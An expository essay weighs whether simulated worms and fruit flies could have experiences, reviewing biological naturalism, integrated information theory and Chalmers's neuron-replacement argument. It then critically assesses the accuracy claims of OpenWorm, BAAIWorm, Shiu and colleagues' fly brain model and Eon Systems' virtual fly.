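Respect based on a simulation's origin doesn't require the simulated fly to have moral status. People treat a human corpse with respect because of whose body it was, although it feels nothing. This kind of respect would apply to an unused connectome file as much as to a running simulation, and the simulation's accuracy would make little difference. But people kill flies and discard their bodies without ceremony, so it is hard to see why a map of a fly's brain should get more respect than a fly's body.

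Webb's worry about the future depends on a prediction that carelessness with simulated flies will make people careless with simulated cats or sentient software. He gives no evidence for this, and many people who swat flies are kind to their dogs. Still, his request takes almost no effort to follow, and even someone certain that the simulations feel nothing could agree to it.

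## The case that no digital worm or fly could feel anything

People who reserve moral concern for a faithful copy still accept that a program could have experiences. People who hold the biological view reject this, as do some theorists who base experience on something other than life or computation. If they are right, we will learn more about flies from a more detailed simulation, but the simulation will be no closer to feeling anything.

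### Rainstorms and calculators

The philosopher John Searle pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. He thought that brains produce minds through their physical powers, and that a computer doesn't gain those powers by running a program that describes them. On this view, a simulated fly would not feel pain even when its injury-detecting neurons were active.

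Simulating some processes does reproduce them, though. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, because adding only requires getting from the inputs to the right output. The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts this exception in his prize essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), where he says that simulating a process creates the real thing only if the process is itself a computation. Computational functionalists think experience is a computation, so the rainstorm example doesn't refute them, but it does show that they need a reason for thinking so.

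Kanai and Ma (2026) reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that anyone who denies experience to a simulation must name something relevant to experience that the simulation lacks. They agree that a label is not enough, since an observer can call any number in a computer a voltage. But a fly simulation also has a causal organisation of its own. If an engineer changes the number that represents one neuron's voltage, the numbers for the neurons downstream change too. If experience depends on this kind of organisation, a machine with the right organisation is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma don't claim that any present system has the right organisation.

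Their demand is fair, and critics of digital minds have given at least three different answers to it.

### A body to keep alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks a simulation is not alive, but adds that life need not be based on carbon.

Many neuroscientists think that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when the signals don't match. Seth thinks that perception is the brain's best guess about those causes. The brain also predicts conditions inside the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and uses these predictions to keep those conditions within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are how we experience this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad, since they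 track how well the body is doing. Staying alive also depends on each cell, which has to keep rebuilding itself from the materials around it. Seth suspects that this process can't be separated from the living material that carries it out, and that experience can't be either.

A living fly that finds no food runs out of energy and dies. A modeller could give a simulated fly an energy level that falls over time and makes it search for food, but nothing would happen to the computer if that number reached zero. If good and bad feelings depend on having a life to lose, the simulated fly has no such feelings.

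The early steps of this argument are plausible, and they bear directly on sentience because they concern valence. But a functionalist could accept them all. If feelings exist because they help to regulate a body, then a robot that regulates its battery and temperature in a similar way might have feelings too. To rule this out, Seth needs the further claim that the regulation must extend to the metabolism of living cells, and he offers much less support for that. A reader of *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026), a summary of Seth's essay, made a similar complaint. The reader accepted Seth's observation that brains, unlike computers, have no clear division between hardware and software, but couldn't see why consciousness should require this.

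Seth also notes that everything most people agree is conscious is alive. This is some evidence that consciousness requires life, but until the twentieth century everything that could play chess was alive too, and chess turned out not to require life. Seth acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument and that his position is a minority view.

He is more critical of people who hope to upload themselves by copying the brain in very fine detail. He says that needing so much detail suggests that something other than computation matters, in which case no simulation would be enough. This doesn't follow. Someone might want to include a neuron's ion channels because they change what the neuron computes.

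### No perfect copy in another material

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues against the idea that another material could do exactly what a brain does. He argues that any two systems are functionally alike only to some degree. An artificial neuron might respond a millisecond late, or two signals that used to arrive together might arrive slightly apart. Neurons also don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, because their own activity and the biological processes around them keep changing them. Seth gives an example that involves metabolism: some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products, so a perfect silicon replacement for one of them would need a silicon metabolism.

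Godfrey-Smith admits that this alone doesn't show that biology matters to experience, since an imperfect copy might still feel. He therefore points to the way nervous systems combine signals sent from cell to cell with electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. These rhythms depend partly on movements of charged particles that are too weak to make a neuron fire. He conjectures that this combination is central to felt experience, in which sights, bodily sensations and moods all affect one another.

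Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from flies. Researchers in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates, and used traces of the flicker in the brain to tell which one a fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the large object. After the researchers paired the small one with activity in a reward circuit, the flies were more likely to attend to it. A faster rhythm that the brain itself produces, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, also synchronized with the small object's flicker. Godfrey-Smith says that even *Hydra*, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has large-scale patterns of this general kind, but he doesn't know whether nematodes do.

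These experiments connect the rhythms with attention but don't show that they produce experience. The philosopher Ned Block put a different problem to Godfrey-Smith: if such rhythms matter so much, flickering electric lights should have obvious effects on what we experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and left it open.

Modellers could also add the rhythms to a fly simulation, though a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons leaves out the electrical fields. Godfrey-Smith would say that the computer must physically have such activity, not merely calculate it. Here he relies on Searle's distinction, and a functionalist will ask why calculating the activity isn't enough.

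### The causal structure of the hardware

Integrated information theory gives a third answer, that experience depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that the properties this theory appeals to are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of the system's cause-and-effect structure would be lost by cutting the system where the cut does least damage. Cutting a heap of sand in two doesn't change how its grains affect one another, so its Φ is zero.

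Under integrated information theory, when groups of parts overlap, only the group with the highest Φ has an experience. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe five small groups with a Φ of 0.19 each, which together form a larger system with a Φ of 0.03. The theory implies that each small group has a tiny experience and the larger system has none.

Tononi and Koch expect much the same of an ordinary computer. The theory applies to the physical machine, not to the neurons described in its software. Each transistor connects to only a few others, whereas a neuron in the fly's brain makes about 390 synapses on average. They therefore suspect that a computer would form many tiny groups with very low Φ, even while running an accurate biophysical simulation of a human brain. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this would be true whatever software the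 computer ran. A computer simulating an injured fly might then contain traces of experience, but it would also contain them when running a spreadsheet, and none of them would be the fly's pain.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory to pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that perfectly simulated the other. The theory implied that the two systems' experiences would differ, whatever the simulated system was doing.

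This makes it surprising that Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, cites the theory to support the idea that an emulated insect might be conscious. Collins writes that it "lends credence to substrate independence", which he defines as the idea that equivalent information processing produces the same experiences in any material. The paper he cites, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), does apply the theory to logic gates as well as neurons, so he is right that the theory doesn't require living tissue. But he is wrong about equivalent information processing, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi explicitly say is not enough to produce the same experiences.

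They are much more open to neuromorphic chips, whose circuits physically resemble networks of neurons. Tononi and Koch see no reason why a neuromorphic model of the human brain couldn't one day approach our level of consciousness, provided that the model is built into the hardware rather than run as software on a digital computer. SpiNNaker, one of the neuromorphic machines Collins recommends, probably wouldn't qualify, because it consists of many conventional processors that run models of neurons as software.

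The evidence for the theory comes mostly from brains. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and varied in people who are awake, and simpler or more local in people under anaesthesia or in deep sleep. But anaesthesia changes what a brain computes as well as how its parts affect one another, so these results can't show which of the two matters in a computer. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a realistic system. The theory also implies that a light sensor attached to a single memory element has a tiny amount of experience, which many people will take as a reason to doubt it.

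### Replacing a worm's neurons one by one

The best-known reply to views like these is a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*. Suppose a worm feels something unpleasant when it touches acid. A surgeon replaces one of its 302 neurons with a chip that receives and sends the same signals at the same times. The other 301 neurons carry on as before, and the worm still backs away from acid. The surgeon replaces the rest one by one until all 302 are chips. If the worm now feels nothing, its feeling either vanished at one swap or faded gradually.

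Chalmers designed the argument for people, in whom both outcomes seem strange. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron out of tens of billions could switch off a pain. If the pain faded instead, a person halfway through the process would sincerely complain of agony while feeling almost nothing, even though she was reasoning normally. Chalmers concludes that the experience would most likely stay the same.

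Godfrey-Smith and Seth object that no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to respond as the neuron might have responded on another occasion. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change with use, and that small differences would build up over time. This reply is weaker for the worm, which has only 302 neurons and lives for about two weeks, so the differences would have less time to accumulate and fewer neurons to affect.

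In other ways the worm weakens Chalmers's argument. It doesn't report its feelings and probably has no beliefs about them, so if they faded it wouldn't be mistaken about anything. A sudden loss of feeling is also easier to accept when replacing one neuron changes a three-hundredth of the nervous system. And the argument has to assume that the worm felt something to begin with, which nobody knows. Chalmers's supporters would do better to make the argument about humans and, if it succeeds, apply the general lesson to worms. The worm's silence helps critics, but it isn't evidence that chips can't feel.

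In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen resists the argument even for humans. He assumes that the boundary of consciousness is vague and that the brain activity behind an experience works as a whole. Removing grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain makes the difference. Similarly, after 150 swaps there might be no fact about whether the worm still feels anything. And if its experience depends on the activity as a whole, the experience needn't get fainter with each swap. The worm could then go from clearly feeling to clearly not feeling, through a stage where the question has no answer, without the sudden loss or gradual fading that Chalmers finds implausible.

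Many people find it hard to imagine a creature for which there is no fact about whether it feels anything, although Godfrey-Smith also doubts that there is a sharp line between creatures that feel and those that don't. So little is known about large-scale rhythms in the worm that the claim that the activity works as a whole would need separate support there. Mogensen concludes only that we should be less confident that experience can exist in very different materials, not that it can't.

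Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it ends with 302 chips wired together inside a worm, whereas a worm simulation is usually one processor updating a list of numbers. Chalmers tries to extend the argument to that case by merging the chips step by step until only one remains. Integrated information theory implies that experience could be lost during the merging, because the physical causal structure changes even though the behaviour doesn't. The argument is therefore more convincing as a case for artificial neurons than for software.

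### From a worm to a mouse

On all three accounts, the size of a simulation makes no difference, so even a perfect simulation of a mouse's brain on ordinary processors would lack the mouse's feelings, just as today's worm programs lack the worm's. Under integrated information theory, a bigger computer might contain more scraps of experience, but they wouldn't combine into the mouse's experience.

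The accounts disagree about whether an electronic worm could feel anything. Suppose engineers built 302 electronic neurons and physically connected them as in the worm. If the causal structure matched closely enough, integrated information theory implies that the device would be about as conscious as the worm. Godfrey-Smith would also look for large-scale electrical activity, and for sensing and action that give the device a point of view. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, but this device would still have no metabolism to maintain. If integrated information theory is correct, a laboratory simulating a mouse could avoid creating suffering by using standard chips instead of neuromorphic ones, even though the simulation would behave identically on both.

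None of this justifies certainty that programs can't feel. Seth says that anyone who claims to know for sure what would create or avoid artificial consciousness is overstepping. Someone who is 80% sure that no program can feel might still object to experiments on a faithful emulation of a mouse, because few people would dismiss a one-in-five chance of torturing a mouse.

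## What the worm simulations reproduce

If programs can feel at all, what a simulated worm might feel depends on how much of the worm is simulated. Researchers have had a map of the worm's neural wiring since 1986, and several teams have tried to turn it into a complete virtual animal. Around 1997, the NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned to model the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. According to a history of the field by OpenWorm, a later project with the same goal, NemaSys members published four papers on parts of the model but never finished it. A group in Tokyo released an initial report on a "Perfect *C. elegans*" in about 1998 and nothing after it.

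The main obstacle was a shortage of data on how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers can measure this with a fine electrode, but only in one or a few cells at a time, in a worm they have cut open and immobilised. They can watch many more neurons in a crawling worm by making active cells glow, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about half of the nervous system, and that one of the largest sets has fewer than two images per second. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that measured signals often spread differently from predictions based on the anatomy, so modellers cannot work out the missing activity from the map alone.

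### OpenWorm

OpenWorm began in 2011 and relies on volunteers. One of its long-term goals is to reproduce the behaviour of an ordinary worm in a variety of environments (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015, *The OpenWorm Project*). The project has two main programs, one for the nervous system and one for the body.

The nervous system program, c302, can build the worm's network from simple integrate-and-fire neurons or much more detailed ones. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) explain in *c302* that they made the level of detail adjustable because nobody had determined how much the worm's behaviour requires. The body program, Sibernetic, represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. Some behave like liquid, some like elastic tissue, and some form solid boundaries such as the surface under the worm. At each step, the program calculates how neighbouring particles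 push and pull on one another.

In a living worm, a signal from a motor neuron raises the calcium level in a muscle cell, which makes the muscle contract. The program c302 calculates these calcium levels, and Sibernetic converts them into forces that bend the virtual worm's body. But *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the body sends no signals back to the neurons. If the virtual worm hits an obstacle, its body may buckle, but its neurons' activity does not change. The modellers also set that activity by hand, and they called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

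OpenWorm now describes its core model as working and validated, and says the speed, wavelength and frequency of the model's crawling are within 15% of a real worm's. It also says the simulations last 15 milliseconds. If that means 15 milliseconds of the worm's life, it is hard to see how anyone could measure the crawling frequency, because a real worm takes a second or two to complete one crawling wave.

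OpenWorm's *DD019* (February 2026) proposes a simulated sense of touch. When someone taps the dish, a living worm backs away. OpenWorm has a model of the circuit responsible, but according to a note in its code, the model "does not produce the correct behavior". The circuit's sensory neurons receive no input, and the programmers drive its motor neurons with an artificial wave. The developers propose to calculate how much a tap deforms the skin and pass the result to the touch neurons. The virtual worm should then reverse within a second, travel backwards by at least one body length, and resume crawling forwards within ten seconds. As of February, the developers had not yet written several of the necessary programs.

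### A worm on wheels

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, used the connectome to control a Lego robot. He ran 302 copies of a small program, one for each neuron. If neuron A had three synapses onto neuron B, each firing of A added 3 to B's total. B fired when its total reached a threshold, and if it didn't reach it within a set time, the total went back to zero.

Busbice chose which parts of the robot would stand in for which parts of the worm. He connected a microphone to the neurons for smell and taste, and a sonar to the "nose-touch" neurons, so that an obstacle within 20 centimetres activated them (Wei, *First digital animal*, 2014). He replaced the worm's 95 body muscles with two motors, one for the left wheel and one for the right. According to Engadget's *Lego car becomes an avatar for a worm* (2014), the robot headed towards Busbice when he whistled and reversed when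 it detected an obstacle, although he had programmed neither response. In O'Reilly's *BioCoder #5* (2014), Busbice asked whether wiring alone can give rise to behaviour and answered with "a resounding yes, at least for simpler animals".

The robot does suggest that the worm's wiring contains a usable route from its nose to its muscles for backing up. But a few lines of ordinary code could make a robot drive forwards and reverse at walls, and Busbice's choices account for much of this robot's behaviour. Its nose-touch neurons respond to a wall 200 worm-lengths away, whereas a living worm has to bump into something with its nose. It also runs on wheels, so it doesn't have to coordinate dozens of muscles as a worm does to crawl. In a later version for hobbyists, described in GoLabs' *Worm Brain Simulator*, the robot moves forwards because the program stimulates its food-sensing neurons whenever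 no obstacle is near.

A good test would be to shuffle the connections at random and see whether the robot still avoids walls. If it did, the worm's particular wiring would have little to do with the result. A reviewer suggested the same test for Tuthill's virtual fly, which walked using a worm's connectome. Even if the robot hit walls with shuffled wiring, this would show only that the robot with the original wiring had copied a reflex. OpenWorm's *Archived Projects & Historical Context* now lists the robot as a "historical demonstration" based on a simplified connectome.

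### Zhao and colleagues' model

In December 2024, Zhao and colleagues published a much more detailed virtual worm, BAAIWorm, in *Nature Computational Science*. Lei Ma led the work, and an announcement from his research centre, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes the model as a simulation of the entire 302-neuron nervous system (*Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*). But Zanichelli and colleagues count only 136 neurons in the model and list the rest of the network as work still to do.

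Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire all-or-nothing spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a poor model of them. Zhao and colleagues instead divided each neuron into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, each with its own voltage. Models of this kind generally calculate the voltage *V* of a segment from an equation like this one:

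*C* d*V*/d*t* = Σ *g*<sub>k</sub>(*E*<sub>k</sub> − *V*) + *I*

Here *C* is the segment's capacity to store charge. Each type of ion channel, *k*, pulls the voltage towards its own level *E*<sub>k</sub>, with a strength *g*<sub>k</sub> that depends on how many are open. *I* is the current arriving from neighbouring segments, synapses, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. BAAIWorm has 14 types of channel. Because a model neuron has separate voltages along its length, it could in principle combine signals internally, as the steering neuron does in Birch's example.

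The team fitted the model in two stages. In the first, they compared individual model neurons with electrode recordings from five representative cells, then assigned settings to the other neurons according to their function. In the second, they adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the whole network behaved realistically. They didn't require each synapse to match the chemical that the real neuron releases, so a connection that excites its target in the worm might inhibit it in the model.

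To check the network, the team calculated how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together, and compared these correlations with those in recordings from living worms. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the mean squared error was 0.076. The typical error is the square root of that, about 0.28, so a pair with a correlation of 0.5 in the worm might easily have one of 0.2 or 0.8 in the model. Because the team had tuned the network to reproduce realistic activity, the error mostly measures how well the tuning worked.

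BAAIWorm's body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, one more than the real worm has, to keep the model symmetrical. Sibernetic simulates the surrounding fluid particle by particle, but BAAIWorm calculates only the thrust and drag on the body's surface, which is fast enough to run in real time at 30 frames a second. The virtual worm also has the feedback that OpenWorm's lacks. The food concentration around it affects its sensory neurons, the network's activity contracts its muscles, and its movement changes the concentration it senses next. It zigzags towards the food much as a living worm does.

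The zigzag is the closest thing to a prediction here, since the team tuned the connections to recordings of neural activity and not to the worm's path. But it also depends on how they translated that activity into muscle contractions. When they removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, activity across the network changed and the simulated worm moved forwards less well. This shows that the model's movement depends on its wiring, which nobody has established for Busbice's robot. It is a weak test of accuracy, though, because almost any model of a worm should crawl badly after losing all its synapses. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025), by two philosophers who take the moral status of brain emulations seriously, describes the worm simulations of 2024 as imperfect and limited to a few behaviours.

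### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that includes more of the nervous system than BAAIWorm, but in less detail. The base model, built with a toolkit called modWorm, has 279 neurons, nearly all of the worm's neurons outside the throat. Each has a single voltage, and the researchers didn't tune individual neurons or synapses to produce any behaviour. A steady current fed into neurons associated with crawling makes the virtual worm crawl forwards or backwards, and a well-timed pulse during crawling makes it turn or back away. Deleting neurons from the model reproduced some of the changes in touch responses that biologists had seen after destroying the same neurons in living worms. These results are better evidence than a tuned model's success, because the researchers hadn't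 adjusted the wiring to produce them.

In one test of the model's accuracy, Kim and colleagues applied a travelling wave of force to the virtual body. They calculated the neural activity that would accompany the wave, then let the model nervous system use that activity to move the body. The resulting postures differed from those of real worms by 4.6% when crawling forwards and 3.6% when crawling backwards, within the 6.7% margin the researchers took from living worms. When the force moved the body without the nervous system, the error was about 20%. The simulated neurons therefore made the movement much more wormlike, but the researchers had supplied the wave.

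Other recent models learn from recordings of many neurons at once. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict each worm's neural activity from its earlier activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best networks stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The method would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to reach about two minutes. Even a perfect forecast would not make these networks emulations, because they have no body or senses and need not copy the mechanisms that produce the activity they predict.

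*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) combines recordings with the wiring to model about 15 neurons that control crawling, with more than 100 others providing their input. The model reproduces the seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing, but much simpler models can do so as well. The published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, cites one that treats the switches as jumps between states with fixed probabilities. A match in the timing of the switches is therefore weak evidence that the model has the worm's mechanism.

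*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (May 2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movements from neural recordings kept out of its training data. The model can also infer neural activity from the worm's shape. To make this manageable, the researchers assumed that each neuron's activity is independent of the others' once the behaviour is known. The assumption makes the model useful for translating between brain and body, but it leaves out most of the interactions between neurons that a functionalist would care about.

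### Learning, changes of state and harm

The simulations do worst on learning, lasting changes of state and responses to harm, which bear more on sentience than crawling does.

Nobody has shown BAAIWorm, modWorm or OpenWorm's virtual worm learning to approach or avoid a smell, as living worms do. Researchers tune some of these models beforehand, which is different from a simulated worm changing its own connections because of what happens to it. OpenWorm's proposal for simulating touch explicitly leaves out even the simplest kind of learning, in which a living worm responds less and less to repeated taps. It also leaves out the opposite effect, in which a worm becomes more responsive.

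Living worms also switch between roaming, when they move quickly and seldom turn, and dwelling, when they move slowly and turn often. They become still and unresponsive when they are full, starved or stressed. The premotor model switches between moving forwards and backwards, but these states are much briefer. Simeon and colleagues' recordings included sleeping worms, so their networks may be able to continue a sleeping worm's pattern of activity for a few seconds. However, the networks have no body that could become tired or hungry. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can affect a worm's neurons for hours.

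The simulated worms' responses to harm are, at best, reflexes that end soon after the stimulus does. modWorm's virtual worm backs away when researchers stimulate the right neurons, and Busbice's robot reverses at walls. BAAIWorm's published behaviour involves food, not injury. OpenWorm's proposed circuit would include neurons that detect harsh touch but not the worm's response to harmful chemicals.

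No whole-worm simulation has yet been shown to learn from experience, sleep, grow hungry, settle into roaming or dwelling, become more sensitive after an injury, or give up food to avoid something harmful. These behaviours make people wonder whether living worms can feel, although a worm may do all of these things and feel nothing.

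## What the fly simulations reproduce

The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's entire nervous system. The first simulation of the whole fly brain correctly predicted the results of well over a hundred tests on living flies, with almost no tuning. Those tests involved only feeding and grooming. Much of what later virtual flies do on screen comes from software that isn't based on a fly's brain.

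### One number set by hand

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult female. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that follows two equations:

d*v*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = (*g*<sub>i</sub> − (*v*<sub>i</sub> − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

d*g*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*g*<sub>i</sub> / *τ*

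Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is the voltage of neuron *i*, and *V*<sub>rest</sub> is its resting level, −52 millivolts. The input *g*<sub>i</sub> is the combined effect of spikes that have recently reached the neuron. *T* (20 milliseconds) determines how slowly the voltage responds, and *τ* (5 milliseconds) determines how quickly the input fades. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting level, which is the "leak". If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

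When neuron *j* fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds *A*<sub>ij</sub> × *W* to *g*<sub>i</sub>. *A*<sub>ij</sub> is again the signed count of synapses from *j* onto *i*, and *W* is 0.275 millivolts per synapse, the same throughout the brain. A spike that arrives through 12 excitatory synapses therefore adds 3.3 millivolts to the input. The input fades faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage rises by only about half a millivolt. A resting neuron fires only if its voltage rises by 7 millivolts, which takes spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same moment.

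Shiu and colleagues chose the value of *W* themselves and took the other numbers from earlier research on flies. They set *W* so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a particular feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that probably release the chemicals GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including the 7% or so that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. Glutamate can have either effect in flies. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

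Left alone, the model does nothing. No neuron fires until a modeller stimulates some of them, whereas many living neurons fire without any stimulus.

### Sugar, water and dust

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons on one side, MN9 fired, more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of living flies, which curve the proboscis towards the food.

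The team also shuffled the strengths of the connections at random and activated the sugar neurons again, a kind of test that nobody seems to have run on Busbice's worm robot. MN9 had fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with the shuffled wiring. The model's response to sugar therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring.

Some predictions were new. Biologists had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though less than bitter-sensing neurons did. Shiu and colleagues then tested living flies, using light to switch on neurons they had engineered to respond to it. Switching on the Ir94e neurons made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, but not to strong. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons stopped them from responding to either.

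The model also predicted which neurons a fly needs in order to drink. The team tested these predictions by silencing neurons, and the model was right about five of the six it had marked as necessary and four of the five it had marked as unnecessary.

Flies groom their antennae when something disturbs them. The team activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the model's antennae, and the simulation identified the types of neuron that biologists had already linked to this behaviour. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, but only the first group activated it strongly in the model. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference, which a simple count of synapses would not have predicted. The grooming results are a more independent test than the feeding results, because the team had set *W* using the feeding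 circuit.

These successes involve a small part of the brain. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated 455 of the 127,400 neurons, or about 0.4%. This doesn't look much like a global workspace, in which information spreads widely, although the tests weren't designed to detect one. The model's response to bitter tastes is weak evidence that it feels anything unpleasant. Bitter signals stop the model from feeding by inhibiting neurons just before the motor neurons, and a circuit could do that without anything tasting bad.

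### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against living flies, and 91% were right. Most of these predictions came from one experiment, in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis. The model's predictions were right for 101 types, or 95%. But only 14 types made the flies extend the proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. Of the predictions tested outside this experiment, 84% were right.

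The model still did much better than guessing. Of the 11 neuron types it predicted would trigger proboscis extension, ten did. But the 91% measures its accuracy on questions about particular neurons, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether activating it starts feeding. It doesn't mean the model reproduces 91% of what a fly does, since nobody tested most of that behavior.

This is almost certainly the source of the "91% behavior accuracy" that Andregg claimed for Eon's virtual fly. He said the fly achieved it using only the graph of connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Shiu and colleagues' model had the same four components and no body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes a claim that this model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, a figure that probably comes from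 the light experiment. If both attributions are right, neither figure comes from comparing Eon's fly with a living one.

### A trained model of motion vision

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, in a grid of 721 columns that matches the facets of the eye. Each model neuron's voltage rises and falls smoothly, without spikes, as it does in many of the real cells.

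Lappalainen and colleagues had a computer find 734 numbers for their model, whereas Shiu and colleagues set one by hand. The 734 numbers were the resting voltage and response speed of each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. The researchers showed video clips to the model's eye, and the computer adjusted the numbers until a second, smaller network could work out from the neurons' activity how things in the clip were moving. The smaller network received only the activity at a single instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

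The team trained 50 versions with the same wiring and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 published studies, none of which it had used in training. Some real cells respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which it was known. They also identified the cells known to detect the direction of motion. Versions with random settings predicted these light preferences mostly correctly but did badly on direction.

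The 50 versions ended up with different settings even though they had the same wiring and task, so the wiring narrows down how the circuit works but doesn't settle it. The model covers only an early stage of vision. Lappalainen and colleagues compare this part of the fly's brain to the mammalian retina, and few people think a retina sees or feels anything on its own.

### Bodies that already know how to walk

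NeuroMechFly is a virtual fly body based on X-ray scans of a real one. *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version, which has eyes that divide the scene into 721 patches, odour sensors on the head, and sticky feet. Without the stickiness, the fly slipped on slopes of 30 degrees, but with it the fly could sometimes climb slopes steeper than vertical.

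Six linked oscillators, one for each leg, produce the walking. Each repeatedly lifts and lowers its leg, using steps recorded from living flies, and extra rules free a leg that gets stuck. The rest of the system has to supply only two numbers, one for each side of the body, which set the strength and rhythm of that side's oscillators. If the numbers differ, the simulated fly turns.

Very simple programs can produce those two numbers. In one demonstration, the fly reached an attractive smell while avoiding two unpleasant ones. The program compared the strength of each smell on the left and right of the head, gave attractive and unpleasant smells weights of opposite sign, and turned the fly accordingly. It did this without a simulated brain, although the fly looks as if it is choosing what it likes.

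A second body, flybody, can also fly. Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built it from microscope images of a female fly. It has 67 body parts, and its joints can move in 102 ways. To control it, the team trained one artificial neural network to copy about an hour of recorded walking and another to copy under a minute of recorded flight. The flight recordings came from a larger species of fruit fly. The team rewarded both networks for matching the real flies' movements, and neither network uses a connectome.

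Both virtual bodies move like real flies, although neither has a fly's nervous system. Watching a virtual fly move is therefore not enough to tell whether a brain model controls it, let alone how good that model is.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly. In the company's video, the virtual fly follows taste cues across a sandy floor, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats some banana. Eon Systems describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

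1. The software activates sensory neurons that match events in the virtual world. When virtual dust builds up, for example, it activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few output neurons. Two descending neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly, another called oDN1 sets its forward speed, and others start grooming. MN9 starts feeding.
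4. Controllers trained to imitate living flies turn these signals into movements of the joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

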